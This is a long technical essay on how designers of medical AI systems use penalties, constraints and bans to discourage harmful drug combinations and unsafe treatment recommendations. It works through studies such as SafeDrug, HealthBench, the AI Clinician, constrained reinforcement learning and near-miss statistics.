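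To discourage this, Yang and colleagues added an interaction loss:

L_ddi = Σᵢ Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ ôᵢ ôⱼ

Here ôᵢ is the output for drug *i*, and Dᵢⱼ is 1 if drugs *i* and *j* are a flagged pair and 0 otherwise. Suppose the outputs for A, B and C are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the only flagged pair is A and B. The formula counts the pair in both orders, so the loss is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.44. Drug C adds nothing to the loss. If training lowers the output for B to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.54 and the program stops recommending B.

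The loss doesn't specify which drug to drop. Slightly reducing B's output lowers the loss by 1.8 times the reduction, compared with 1.6 times for A, so the loss alone pushes the lower output down harder. That may be a sensible default, but the patient could still need B more than A.

The total loss combines this penalty with the prediction loss, L_pred:

L = β × L_pred + (1 − β) × L_ddi

The weight β depends on the interaction rate, the share of recommended pairs that are flagged. If the rate is at or below a target γ, β is 1 and the penalty has no effect. Above the target,

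β = max(0, 1 − (rate − γ) ÷ K)

where K controls how quickly the penalty takes over. Yang and colleagues set γ to 6% and K to 0.05. The doctors' own prescriptions had an interaction rate of 8.08%, and at that rate the interaction loss gets about 42% of the weight. From 11% upwards it gets all of the weight, and the program stops learning from the doctors' choices for that patient.

In the three-drug example, one of the three pairs is flagged, a rate of 33%, so only the penalty counts. If the program also recommended four drugs with no flagged interactions, one of 21 pairs would be flagged. The rate would fall to 4.8%, below the target, and the penalty would disappear even though the patient would still receive A and B together. A limit on the number of flagged pairs, or on the expected harm from them, would not have this problem.

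### Interaction rates and accuracy

With a 6% target, SafeDrug's interaction rate was 5.89%. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Jaccard score, which is the number of drugs on both the program's list and the doctor's list divided by the number on at least one list. If the doctor prescribes A, B and C and the program recommends B, C and D, the score is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. SafeDrug's average score was 0.521.

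The reported 19% reduction in interactions and 3% gain in accuracy are each relative to the earlier model that did best on that measure. That model was LEAP for interactions, with a rate of 7.31%, and GAMENet for accuracy, with a Jaccard score of 0.507.

Yang and colleagues also trained separate models with nine different targets, which gives better evidence of the effect of the penalty itself. The table shows five of the nine.

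| Target rate | Actual rate | Drugs recommended per visit | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.73% | 13.8 | 0.420 |
| 2% | 2.54% | 17.6 | 0.474 |
| 4% | 3.81% | 18.9 | 0.508 |
| 6% | 5.89% | 19.9 | 0.521 |
| 8% | 7.22% | 20.8 | 0.525 |

Lowering the target from 8% to 4% roughly halved the interaction rate and reduced accuracy only slightly. Below 4%, accuracy fell faster. At a target of zero, the program recommended about six fewer drugs per visit than at 6%, and the study cannot show whether patients needed those drugs. The models exceeded the four strictest of the nine targets, so the target works as a strong penalty and not as a guaranteed limit, although Yang and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on the interaction rate.

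Even at the 5.89% rate, about 11 of the 190 pairs in a list of 20 drugs would be flagged. Either SafeDrug's recommendations are often dangerous or many of the flags are not very informative.

In *HiRef*, Chok, Kim and colleagues (2025) retrained SafeDrug and nine other models on MIMIC-III and its larger successor, MIMIC-IV. Their own model, HiRef, uses the hierarchy of medical codes to handle rare diagnoses and has no interaction loss. MoleRec (2023) controls interactions during training, as SafeDrug does, and LAMRec (2024) uses information about each drug label to match patients with drugs.

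| Model | Interaction rate, MIMIC-III | Jaccard, MIMIC-III | Interaction rate, MIMIC-IV | Jaccard, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDrug | 6.2% | 0.464 | 6.6% | 0.435 |
| MoleRec | 7.0% | 0.480 | 7.7% | 0.466 |
| LAMRec | 6.2% | 0.470 | 6.3% | 0.479 |
| HiRef | 7.8% | 0.483 | 9.2% | 0.499 |

SafeDrug still had one of the lowest interaction rates, but it had lost its advantage in accuracy. On MIMIC-IV, its prescriptions matched doctors' less often than those of logistic regression, a much simpler method, which scored 0.463. HiRef was the most accurate model on both databases and had a higher interaction rate than the other three in the table. The missing penalty may not explain that whole difference, because the models differ in many other ways. LAMRec's interaction rate was about the same as SafeDrug's or lower, and it was more accurate on MIMIC-IV, so a low rate doesn't always require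 a large loss of accuracy.

### Flagged pairs that doctors prescribe

Chok and colleagues left the interaction rate out of their main results and explained why in an appendix. They argue that TWOSIDES flags drug pairs because of statistical associations and that many of those pairs appear in real prescriptions, so a model that strictly avoids them may contradict clinical practice and perform worse. They credit earlier work on Carmen, a 2023 model, with the same point.

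The objection is strongest if doctors prescribe these pairs knowingly. A doctor may accept a raised risk of bleeding because both drugs are necessary, and order extra blood tests to catch it early. A penalty that doesn't account for the reason and the monitoring would count this as a mistake. But prescription records don't show what the doctor knew, and Yang and colleagues suggest that doctors might have prescribed some of the flagged pairs in the same records by mistake. Pharmacists could help settle this by reviewing a sample of flagged prescriptions and judging whether each doctor had a good reason.

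The claim about worse performance is also partly circular, because performance means agreement with doctors. If a doctor prescribed A, B and C and the program drops B to avoid an interaction, its Jaccard score falls from 1 to 0.67, whether dropping B would have helped or harmed the patient. The interaction rate has the opposite bias, since it improves whenever the program drops B, and neither measure uses patient outcomes.

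Chok and colleagues also report alternative measures. One, taken from the Carmen paper, counts only flagged pairs that are absent from the prescriptions in the test data. This excludes almost all interactions. HiRef's rate on MIMIC-III falls from 7.8% to 0.02%, and SafeDrug's from 6.2% to 0.012%. The remaining differences between models are so small that chance could explain many of them.

This measure probably leaves out too many interactions. If one doctor mistakenly gave A and B to one patient in the test data, the measure would not count that pair for any patient. It also leaves out more pairs as the test data grow, because a larger set of prescriptions contains more unusual pairs. HiRef's full interaction rate was higher on MIMIC-IV than on MIMIC-III, yet its rate on this measure was less than half as high on MIMIC-IV. Comparing each recommendation with the same patient's prescription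 would be stricter, although it would still treat that doctor's mistake as correct.

Another measure reduces the influence of weak evidence by giving more weight to drug pairs with a higher confidence score in TWOSIDES. On MIMIC-III, it roughly halved every model's interaction rate but barely changed the ranking of the 11 models, with only two neighbours swapping places. A high confidence score also doesn't mean that an interaction is severe, and a heavily reported association can still come from the patients' underlying disease.

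Chok and colleagues used both ideas to evaluate models, not to train them. A designer could put the confidence score into the interaction loss by replacing the 1 for a flagged pair with, say, 0.5, which would cut the loss in the three-drug example from 1.44 to 0.72. Excluding every pair that appears in past prescriptions would be less useful, because it would remove nearly the whole penalty.

FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* warns against basing clinical decisions on suspected associations alone. A safer use of TWOSIDES would be to have pharmacists review a list of candidate drug pairs, penalize only the pairs they confirm, and scale each penalty to the likely harm.

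### Negative points for harmful advice

A program that recommends drugs chooses from a fixed list, so its designer can flag unsafe pairs. A language model that answers patients' questions can give harmful advice in too many ways to flag individually. Its designers can instead ask physicians to write criteria for a good answer to a particular question and assign points to each criterion.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a large collection of such criteria. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped to develop its 5,000 conversations. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for misinformation and harmful suggestions, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. The score for an answer is

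score = points from all criteria the answer meets ÷ total positive points available

Suppose a patient with arthritis writes that her methotrexate label used to say "weekly" and now says "daily". Physicians might write these criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells her to take no more until she has spoken to a pharmacist or doctor | +10 |
| Explains that patients with arthritis normally take methotrexate once a week | +6 |
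| Asks how many daily doses she has already taken | +4 |
| Tells her to follow the new label | −10 |

The positive points add up to 20, so an answer that only tells her to follow the label scores −10 ÷ 20, or −0.5. An answer that explains the weekly schedule and asks about earlier doses, but then tells her to follow the label, scores zero because, as with other penalties, points earned elsewhere can cancel out the penalty for dangerous advice. A vague answer that meets none of the criteria also scores zero, although it is much less likely to lead to an overdose.

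The size of the penalty also depends on how many positive criteria the physicians wrote. If this conversation had 50 positive points available instead of 20, the same advice to follow the label would lower the score by 0.2 instead of 0.5. Every conversation counts equally in the final average, so a dangerous error lowers that average less when the conversation has a long list of desirable features.

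Published descriptions differ on what happens to negative scores. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which uses HealthBench to test its models, averages the scores and then limits the average to between 0 and 1. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* limits each answer's score before averaging. For a model that scores 0.9 on one conversation and −0.5 on the methotrexate question, the average is 0.2 under the first procedure and 0.45 under the second, which gives the harmful answer a 0, the same score as a worthless one.

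The difference could matter more in training than in testing. When designers use criteria as rewards, the model typically writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the designer raises every negative score to zero, advice to take the daily dose and a vague reply earn the same reward. Training then doesn't favor the vague reply. Negative points lower the reward only when an answer also earns positive points.

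*Health-SCORE* (2026) applies this kind of reward to health language models, using 29 criteria in seven categories of quality and safety. In a test on HealthBench with a Qwen model of about eight billion parameters, it outperformed a method that only retrieved relevant criteria. A higher HealthBench score does not by itself show that the model gives less harmful advice, because the model could have gained points by adding useful details. To find out whether the penalties work, a designer would have to count how often answers meet the negative criteria before and after training.

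A short list of general criteria is easier to reuse on new conversations than criteria written for each one, but the grader, which is often another language model, needs more medical knowledge to apply it. A grader needs little medical knowledge to check whether an answer tells a patient to follow a particular label, but it must know the safe dose to check whether the answer "gives safe dosing advice." If the grader makes the same mistake as the model being trained, training can reward the harmful answer.

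Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria and may well have had past accidents in mind, but it is unclear whether any criterion in HealthBench or *Health-SCORE* came directly from an incident record.

Near-miss reports could suit this method better than they suit treatment policies. The pharmacist's account of the methotrexate error can support a criterion such as "tells a patient with arthritis to take methotrexate daily" even without the patient's blood counts or the number of uneventful prescriptions. A clinician would still have to confirm that the advice is unsafe, write a realistic question that could prompt it, and choose the number of points. The report would supply a specific mistake that the clinician might not have thought of.

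## Penalties and limits in sequences of treatment decisions

A designer can score a list of drugs or an answer to a patient's question in isolation. In intensive care, where a policy chooses new doses every few hours, the designer has to weigh a penalty on one dose against a reward for survival that may come months later. The AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London built to recommend treatment for sepsis, shows what can result from this trade-off.

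The AI Clinician learned from the records of 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* explains that the system divides each stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient to one of 750 states in each block, and suggests doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor. Its original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care. *medR* gives the values as +100 for survival and −100 for death. According to the University of York, a safety researcher who examined the system pointed out that it had no fixed rules against obviously dangerous choices.

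### Four hazardous scenarios

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and earlier research to define four scenarios in which a patient gets far too much or too little of one of the drugs. Mean arterial pressure is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat. Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, roughly indicates how much fluid the circulation holds. Both are in mm Hg.

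| Scenario | Patient's condition | Choice labelled unsafe | Decision points with this condition | Unsafe choices by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Arterial pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Arterial pressure 55 or below, venous pressure 5 or below | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
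| D | Arterial pressure 75 or above, venous pressure 15 or above, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid dose (over 240 mL an hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a recorded decision matched one of these scenarios, and retrained the system. They found the 30-point penalty by trial and error and describe it as necessary and sufficient to change the policy. They did not derive it from an acceptable number of unsafe choices.

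### What the penalty changed

Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe choices, the original AI Clinician made 20,079, and the retrained version made 18,929. The retrained version made 2,560 fewer unsafe choices than clinicians, which is the 12% reduction that Festor and colleagues report. The original system, which had no penalty, already made 1,410 fewer than clinicians, so the penalty accounts for the other 1,150, a reduction of about 6% from the original system's total.

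The clinicians' total is also uncertain, because the four counts in the table add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Some decisions may fit two scenarios, since a patient with very low pressure in both places can count under A and C, or one of the figures may be a misprint. If the true total were 22,489, the reduction relative to clinicians would be 16%, and the 6% figure would not change.

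The retrained system thus kept about 94% of the original's unsafe recommendations, perhaps partly because the penalty was too small. Survival and death differ by 200 points, so, ignoring any discount, an estimated gain of just over 15 percentage points in the chance of survival outweighs the penalty.

Grouping patients into 750 states may also dilute the penalty. The system gives the same recommendation to every patient in a state, and a state can include patients on both sides of a threshold. Suppose doctors gave no treatment to 100 patients in one state, and ten of them had an arterial pressure below 55. The average penalty for giving no treatment in that state is then 3 points, and an estimated gain of 1.5 percentage points in survival outweighs it. A rule that checked each patient's blood pressure before showing a recommendation would avoid this problem.

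Some of the choices that the penalty discourages may have been right. The University of York describes the scenarios as unquestionably dangerous, but in the published study Festor and colleagues think it likely that clinicians made some of the choices knowingly. For example, after a bleed around the brain, doctors may raise blood pressure with vasopressors to keep blood flowing through arteries that have gone into spasm. The data probably also include dying patients whom staff had decided not to treat for low blood pressure, even though the researchers tried to exclude them.

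An analysis of the patients who received unsafe choices supports this caution. Clinicians were more likely to leave very low blood pressure untreated in patients with lower organ-failure scores and lower lactate. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low readings in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The thresholds are debatable too. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes a traditional target of more than 65 mm Hg in sepsis and a growing view that no single target suits every patient. Festor and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison of clinicians and the original system at a range of blood-pressure thresholds. The system made fewer unsafe choices than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, with no significant difference in C.

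The retrained policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, perhaps because it was penalized for leaving low blood pressure untreated. Festor and colleagues did not assess outcomes, so it is not known whether this would help patients. They conclude that safety improved without much loss of performance, which they measured as a fall in the policy's estimated value from 99.5 to 90. Some of that fall comes from the new reward itself, which subtracts points that the old one did not.

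### A limit instead of a price

Festor and colleagues call their four scenarios safety constraints, but the retrained system has no limit on how often it may choose an unsafe treatment. The usual mathematical form for such a limit is a constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the patient's next state depends only on the present state and the treatment, not on earlier history. At each step the system records a reward *r* for benefit and a separate cost *c* for harm, and the designer looks for the policy that will

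maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ κ

Here E means the average over patients, γ is the discount factor, and κ is the most harm the designer will accept. A common way to solve this problem uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a penalty per unit of harm that changes during training. The program repeatedly improves the policy for the current λ, measures the policy's harm *H*, and updates the multiplier:

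new λ = max(0, λ + η × (H − κ))

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. The penalty rises when harm is above the limit and falls when harm is below it, but never goes below zero.

Suppose a hospital is choosing among three ways of dosing morphine after surgery and will accept at most four breathing complications per 1,000 patients. Each option's score is its benefit minus λ for each complication per 1,000 patients.

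| Dosing | Benefit | Complications per 1,000 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 8 | 84 | 68 |
| Medium | 90 | 4 | 82 | 74 |
| Low | 60 | 1 | 58 | 56 |

With a fixed penalty of 2, the high dose scores best but causes twice as many complications as the hospital accepts (8 versus 4). If the penalty is instead a multiplier λ, updated with step size η = 0.5, it rises to 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 4) = 4. The medium dose then scores best, and λ stops changing because that dose's harm equals the limit.

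Any fixed penalty between 2.5 and 10 would also have selected the medium dose, but the right penalty depends on the patients. On a ward with frailer patients, where every complication rate was twice as high, a fixed penalty of 4 would still select the medium dose, now with eight complications per 1,000. The multiplier would instead rise until the policy used the low dose for at least some patients.

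Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should use limits for any requirement that is not negotiable. Their examples come from general machine learning. In one, a neural network had to be trained with at least half of its connections removed. Finding a suitable fixed penalty took seven full training runs, while a method that used the limit directly took one. In another, a classifier had to give one category an average probability of at least 70%. None of the fixed penalties they tried hit that target, but an adjustable multiplier did over a wide range of step sizes.

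They also prove that sometimes no fixed penalty can work. In the morphine example, if the medium dose had a benefit of 70 instead of 90, the high dose would score best at any penalty below about 5.7 and the low dose at any penalty above it, so the medium dose would never score best. A simple multiplier would also have trouble, swinging back and forth between the high and low doses. Ramirez and colleagues solved a small mathematical problem of this kind by damping the multiplier's movements.

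A policy could also meet the limit in this case by giving the high dose to three patients in seven, chosen at random, and the low dose to the rest. That averages four complications per 1,000, with a benefit of about 77, which is higher than the medium dose's, but few hospitals would accept it. The standard limit applies to the average across patients, so a policy can meet it while some patients face twice the accepted risk. A hospital that wants to protect a particular group, such as patients with poor kidney function, needs a separate limit for that group.

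A limit also makes it easier to see when someone has relaxed a safety requirement. Lowering a penalty from 4 to 3 can look like routine tuning, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, but raising the accepted number of complications from four to six is harder to miss. They concede that a limit met on the training data may not hold on new data. A further difficulty with treatment policies is that designers usually have to estimate a new policy's complication rate from records of other people's decisions.

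Some medical researchers now separate harm from benefit at the outset. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MedGym, a set of test problems whose safety cost depends mainly on whether a sepsis patient's lactate crosses a threshold. The paper's stated reason is that the reward alone may not penalize dangerous states enough.

### Learning the limit from clinicians

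A limit needs a definition of harm, and a definition written by hand can go wrong. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, first tried a simple one for sepsis. For each four-hour block, they counted 1 point of harm if the policy gave more than 2,000 mL of fluid and 1 point if the vasopressor dose exceeded 1 µg/kg/min. The resulting policy almost stopped using vasopressors. Its highest dose was 0.0011 µg/kg/min, about a thousandth of the threshold and far too little to help a patient.

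Fang and colleagues then used inverse constrained learning, which infers what to avoid from what clinicians did. The method needs examples of bad care for comparison, but records don't label them. They therefore trained a model to imitate both the clinicians' doses and the patients' responses, then used it to generate sequences with unrealistically high rewards, on the assumption that a policy optimised for such rewards will break the rules clinicians follow. They trained a second network to assign a low cost to real sequences and a high cost to generated ones. Unlike a Markov model, this network uses the patient's history as well as the current state. Finally, they trained a policy to maximise reward while keeping the learned cost below a limit.

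The experiments used MIMIC-III sepsis records, with some further tests on ventilator settings. The main comparison was with DDPG, an earlier learning method without a safety limit. DDPG recommended more than 0.75 µg/kg/min of vasopressor in 7.4% of cases, compared with 2.3% for doctors. It changed the dose by more than 0.75 µg/kg/min between steps in 21% of cases, compared with 2.5% for doctors. The best policy with the learned limit never exceeded either threshold.

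Fang and colleagues say this policy is not overly conservative, but its highest dose, even for patients in severe shock, was 0.11 µg/kg/min, near the bottom of the 0.1 to 0.2 range they describe as typical. They also report a typical gap (root-mean-square error) of 1.13 between the policy's vasopressor doses and the doctors', but only 0.32 for a policy that gives no vasopressor. A policy that never exceeds 0.11 should have a gap close to 0.32, so the 0.11 maximum and the 1.13 gap cannot describe the same policy on the same scale.

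To estimate whether the policy might save lives, the study ranked equal numbers of patients who had survived and died by how closely their actual doses matched the policy's recommendations. Survivors made up 60.0% of the closest-matching half for the new policy and 51.2% for DDPG. But the same algorithm with no safety cost reached 58.9%, so the learned limit added only about one percentage point. The measure also makes policies that use little vasopressor look better, because the patients who received little were usually less ill. Among ten policies, the new one ranked first on one standard estimate of policy value and last on the other.

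The method assumes that clinicians act safely and optimally, which Fang and colleagues acknowledge may not always be true. In Festor's counts from the same database, clinicians gave little or no treatment in 54% of cases of very low blood pressure. The records alone don't show whether this was often a mistake or often deliberate. If it was often a mistake, a method that treats recorded care as safe will learn to allow it. If it was often deliberate, Festor's penalty discourages good care, and the learned limit may be closer to the truth.

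### Staying in well-documented territory

A policy can also go wrong by recommending treatments that the records barely cover. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a classifier, called a guardian, that draws a boundary around the combinations of patient state and treatment that appear often enough in the data. Each step outside the boundary adds a penalty, and the policy must keep the expected total penalty below a limit.

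The guardian covers states as well as treatments, because a series of ordinary doses can lead to a condition that few recorded patients were in. Predictions from that condition are unreliable. Yan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a policy that satisfies the limit will probably stay inside the boundary for a set number of steps.

A treatment can stay close to the records and still be unsafe, so Yan and colleagues also set limits based on medical knowledge, with penalties when a patient's blood oxygen saturation falls below 92% or urine output falls below 0.5 mL per kilogram an hour. The reward is 1 divided by the organ-failure score, so it rises as the patient's organs recover.

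Yan and colleagues tested the method on 18,923 intensive-care stays for sepsis in MIMIC-III and compared it with seven alternatives, including versions with only one of the two safeguards. The full method had an estimated mortality of 1.38%, compared with 6.32% for clinicians. A closely related method with the guardian but without the medical limits had an estimated mortality of 2.32%. The policy with the medical limits but no guardian almost never matched clinicians' decisions, and they give no mortality estimate for it. The guardian was evidently essential for methods that plan with a learned model of the patient, because without it these methods can exploit the model's errors.

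When Yan and colleagues added the guardian to two methods that don't use a model of the patient, the resulting policies agreed with clinicians at least as often as before, but their estimated mortality rose from 4.86% to 5.53% in one case and from 4.81% to 5.17% in the other. All these figures are estimates from past records, and a drop of more than three-quarters in sepsis deaths from better dosing of two treatments would be extraordinary.

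The guardian also has a drawback for patients with unusual needs. If doctors rarely used a treatment, the policy will tend to avoid it, even when it is the right one. For the same reason, the guardian may keep a policy from making some of the errors behind near misses. If pharmacists always intercept a tenfold overdose, for example, it never appears among the treatments patients received, so it lies outside the boundary even if no one reports it.

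Yan and colleagues contrast their method with shielding, in which a separate program checks each action and replaces unsafe ones before they take effect. They consider such corrections infeasible in medicine. That claim seems too strong, at least for systems that only recommend doses. Sarkar's insulin controller uses fixed rules to cut its proposed doses, and a hospital could screen recommendations the same way before a doctor sees them.

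### Rewards written by a language model

Because hand-written rewards and costs often work poorly, some researchers have asked language models to write them. Fang and colleagues' comparison included a cost function written by a language model. It did better than their own learned cost with one algorithm and worse than no cost with another.

*medR* gives the language model a larger role. The model receives summary statistics for each measurement, such as its average, how often it is missing, and its correlation with death. It chooses the most relevant measurements over repeated attempts, the researchers keep those it chooses consistently, and clinicians check the list. The model then writes several versions of the reward as computer code, in the form

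reward = γ × (health score at the next step) − (health score now) − λ × (dose cost)

The health score is higher when measurements are close to normal and recent. The researchers pick one version of the score by how well its totals track patients' outcomes, the freshness of the data, and improvement achieved with low doses.

They tested the method on three tasks, each with a different database. The table gives estimated policy values, where higher (less negative) is better.

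| Task | Patients | Clinicians | Best hand-written reward | *medR* with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids and vasopressors in sepsis | 7,501 | −54.50 | −13.12 | −12.37 |
| Ventilator settings | 2,168 | −56.94 | −24.30 | −18.96 |
| Dialysis dose | 857 | −87.61 | −34.95 | −34.73 |

*medR* emphasises improvements of 60–77% over clinicians. The margin over the best hand-written reward is much smaller in sepsis and negligible in dialysis, with overlapping confidence intervals in both. Only the ventilator result shows a clear advantage. The scores are also a problem because the researchers calculated them with a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. A policy can therefore score well because two language models produced rewards that favour similar treatments, whether or not patients would benefit.

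Because λ is fixed and no limit is stated, the formula is an ordinary penalty on doses, although it is described as the Lagrangian of a constrained decision process. The size of the penalty therefore needs checking like any other. The sample sepsis reward in the appendix shows how such a reward can go wrong. When its rewards are added up over a patient's stay with the usual discount, all the health scores in between cancel out, leaving only the final health score minus the starting score and the dose penalties.

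The health score is at most 1, and its weight halves every 48 hours. At the end of a 72-hour record, a perfect score is worth 0.35, or 0.17 after discounting at 0.99 an hour. One hour of the highest vasopressor dose subtracts 0.25, so giving that dose for a single hour at the start would subtract more than a complete recovery could add. Three hours of the lowest dose would also subtract more.

A policy that maximised this reward would use vasopressors very sparingly. The trained policies still used them, probably because the learning algorithm kept the policies close to what clinicians did. *medR* reports that these policies tended to recommend lower doses than policies trained on hand-written rewards, and presents this as an advantage. If the rewards used in training had the same proportions as those in the sample code, the lower doses could instead be undertreatment. The sample code would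 also fail to run as printed, because it uses an undefined variable. Clinicians checked which measurements the model selected, but someone also needs to check the code and work out what it rewards.

### When to use a penalty, a limit or a ban

A ban removes an action from a policy's options. It suits an action that is wrong for every patient the ban covers, if the system can recognise the situation from its data. Daily methotrexate for arthritis is a good candidate, and one near-miss report is enough to suggest the ban, because the rule doesn't depend on how often the error happens. A ban would also have eliminated all 18,929 unsafe recommendations that remained after Festor's penalty. But scenario B has legitimate exceptions, such as patients with a bleed around the brain. In such cases the system could withhold the recommendation and ask a doctor to decide, which takes some time but still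 allows the treatment.

A limit is better for harm that no single rule can prevent. Breathing complications from morphine can follow a reasonable dose, and a ban on morphine would leave patients in pain. The hospital can instead decide how many complications it will accept. This limit is useful only if complications are common enough, and recorded well enough, to estimate their rate. A hospital that sees one case every few years can't tell a policy that meets the limit from one that exceeds it several times over.

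A fixed penalty makes sense when people are willing to trade the harm against a benefit and can say roughly at what rate, as with mild nausea from a painkiller. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences of this kind. The designer should still convert the penalty into clinical terms before using it.

A system can combine all three, but the rules may conflict as more are added. Festor and colleagues suggest adding a hazard for large, rapid doses of fluid in patients with heart failure. If such a patient's blood pressure fell below 55, the rule for scenario A would require treatment and the new rule would exclude a large dose of fluid, leaving a vasopressor or a slow infusion. One or two more bans could rule out every treatment, so the designer has to decide in advance what the system does in that case. The safest choice is probably to make no recommendation and call a doctor.

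## Estimating risk from few events

To set a penalty or a limit, a designer needs to know how often a treatment goes wrong, but hospital records may contain only a few events. Suppose drug A has one near miss in 40 uses and drug B has 60 in 4,000. The raw rates are 2.5% and 1.5%, so a penalty proportional to the rate would be two-thirds larger for A. A's penalty would be zero if its one near miss had gone unnoticed, and twice as large if there had been a second in the same 40 uses. One event more or less would barely change the penalty for B, because its rate is based on 60 events.

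The two drugs could easily be equally dangerous. The 95% confidence interval for A's risk runs from 0.06% to 13%, compared with 1.1% to 1.9% for B. If A's true risk were also 1.5%, about 55% of hospitals that used it 40 times would see no near miss, 33% would see one, and 12% would see two or more. Most would set no penalty, and the rest would set one that was too large.

### Adding a prior

A prior is an estimate of the risk from before anyone counted the events, with a weight that reflects how much the designer trusts it. For simple counts, the designer can treat the prior as extra events and extra uses:

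estimated risk = (events + prior events) ÷ (uses + prior uses)

If similar drugs cause about one near miss in 100 uses, the designer could add one event and 100 uses to each drug. A's estimate becomes 2 ÷ 140, or about 1.4%, and B's becomes 61 ÷ 4,100, or about 1.5%. The order reverses, but the difference is now too small to matter. This prior changes A's estimate much more because it supplies 100 of A's 140 uses.

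The order of A and B also depends on the prior's weight. A prior of half an event in 50 uses expresses the same 1% risk with less confidence, and it gives 1.7% for A and 1.5% for B. The order switches at about 82 prior uses, and few designers could justify choosing 100 over 50. If the system's recommendations change between two reasonable priors, the records contain too little data to support either recommendation.

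### When there are no events

A treatment with no recorded events can still be risky. If the true risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on the risk. After 40 uses without a near miss, the risk could still be as high as 7.5%. Ruling out a risk above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 uses without a near miss.

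The rule of three assumes that staff record every event. If they report only a tenth of near misses, the upper limit on the risk after n uses without a report becomes 3 ÷ (0.1 × n), which is 1% for 3,000 uses.

Resampling can't make up for a shortage of events, because artificial records contain no new evidence. In *Applying machine learning to explore the association between biological stress and near misses*, Xu, Arnetz and Arnetz (2022) studied 28 emergency-medicine residents, a quarter of whom reported a near miss during a shift. They used SMOTE to expand the data to 48 points, then put 30% of the points in a test set. Their best models were about 80% accurate, or roughly 12 correct out of 15, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 96%. Always predicting "no near miss" would have been right for 75% of the real residents. Some test points were probably also interpolated from residents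 in the training set, which would make the test too easy.

### Why analysts turn to near misses

Industries with few accidents have long had this difficulty. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, explains that investigators of a single accident may be unable to tell which of the conditions before it mattered and which were coincidence. Disputes over liability can also obscure the causes. Near misses are more common and may reveal the same causes before anyone is hurt. Tamuz describes reports to a US aviation system which showed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed distance. The reports did not reach the right officials, who acted only after several accidents.

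Near misses can also improve a statistical estimate when accident data are sparse, as Bier and Yi (1995) note in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*. They use simulations to compare several ways of doing the calculation. But an analyst still has to know how often a given kind of near miss turns into an accident.

The best-known answer came from Herbert Heinrich, an American writer on industrial safety, who proposed in the 1930s that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents without injury. *Can the Heinrich ratio be used to predict harm from medication errors?* points out that serious harm is so rare that detecting a change in it takes a long time, whereas if such a ratio held in medicine, a hospital could count harmless errors quickly and extrapolate. The ratio spread to medicine. *Quality indicators for ICU*, an Indian guideline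 for intensive care, repeats it but cautions that this "law" was only an estimate.

Critics object that nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's original data are unavailable and his method was unclear. According to Safety and Health Magazine's *Examining the foundation*, the safety writer Fred Manuele noted that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions of his book without explaining why. Manuele also argued that deaths and severe injuries often happen without warning from lesser incidents.

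Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, tested a weaker claim, that lesser incidents predict deaths at the same workplace. They used records from 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012, and compared each mine's incidents in one year with whether anyone died there the next year. Each additional incident without injury was associated with 8% higher odds of a death. After they allowed for hours worked and other injuries, the figure fell to 2%. With the same adjustments, each permanently disabling injury was associated with 37% higher odds, but less severe injuries no longer predicted deaths.

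This supports a modest version of Heinrich's idea. The incidents without injury were serious, since mines must report events such as explosions, roof falls and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes. The study gives no reason to expect the same pattern for minor slips. It also doesn't show that preventing these incidents would prevent deaths, because a badly run mine could have more of both for different reasons.

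### How nuclear regulators score near misses

Nuclear safety analysts avoid a fixed ratio by estimating the danger of each event separately. Bier and Mosleh examined this kind of precursor analysis in 1990. A precursor is an event that could have led to an accident if a few conditions had been different. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses computer models of each plant to calculate the probability of damage to the reactor core, given what had already failed in the event. An event generally counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as an important precursor if it is at least one in 10,000.

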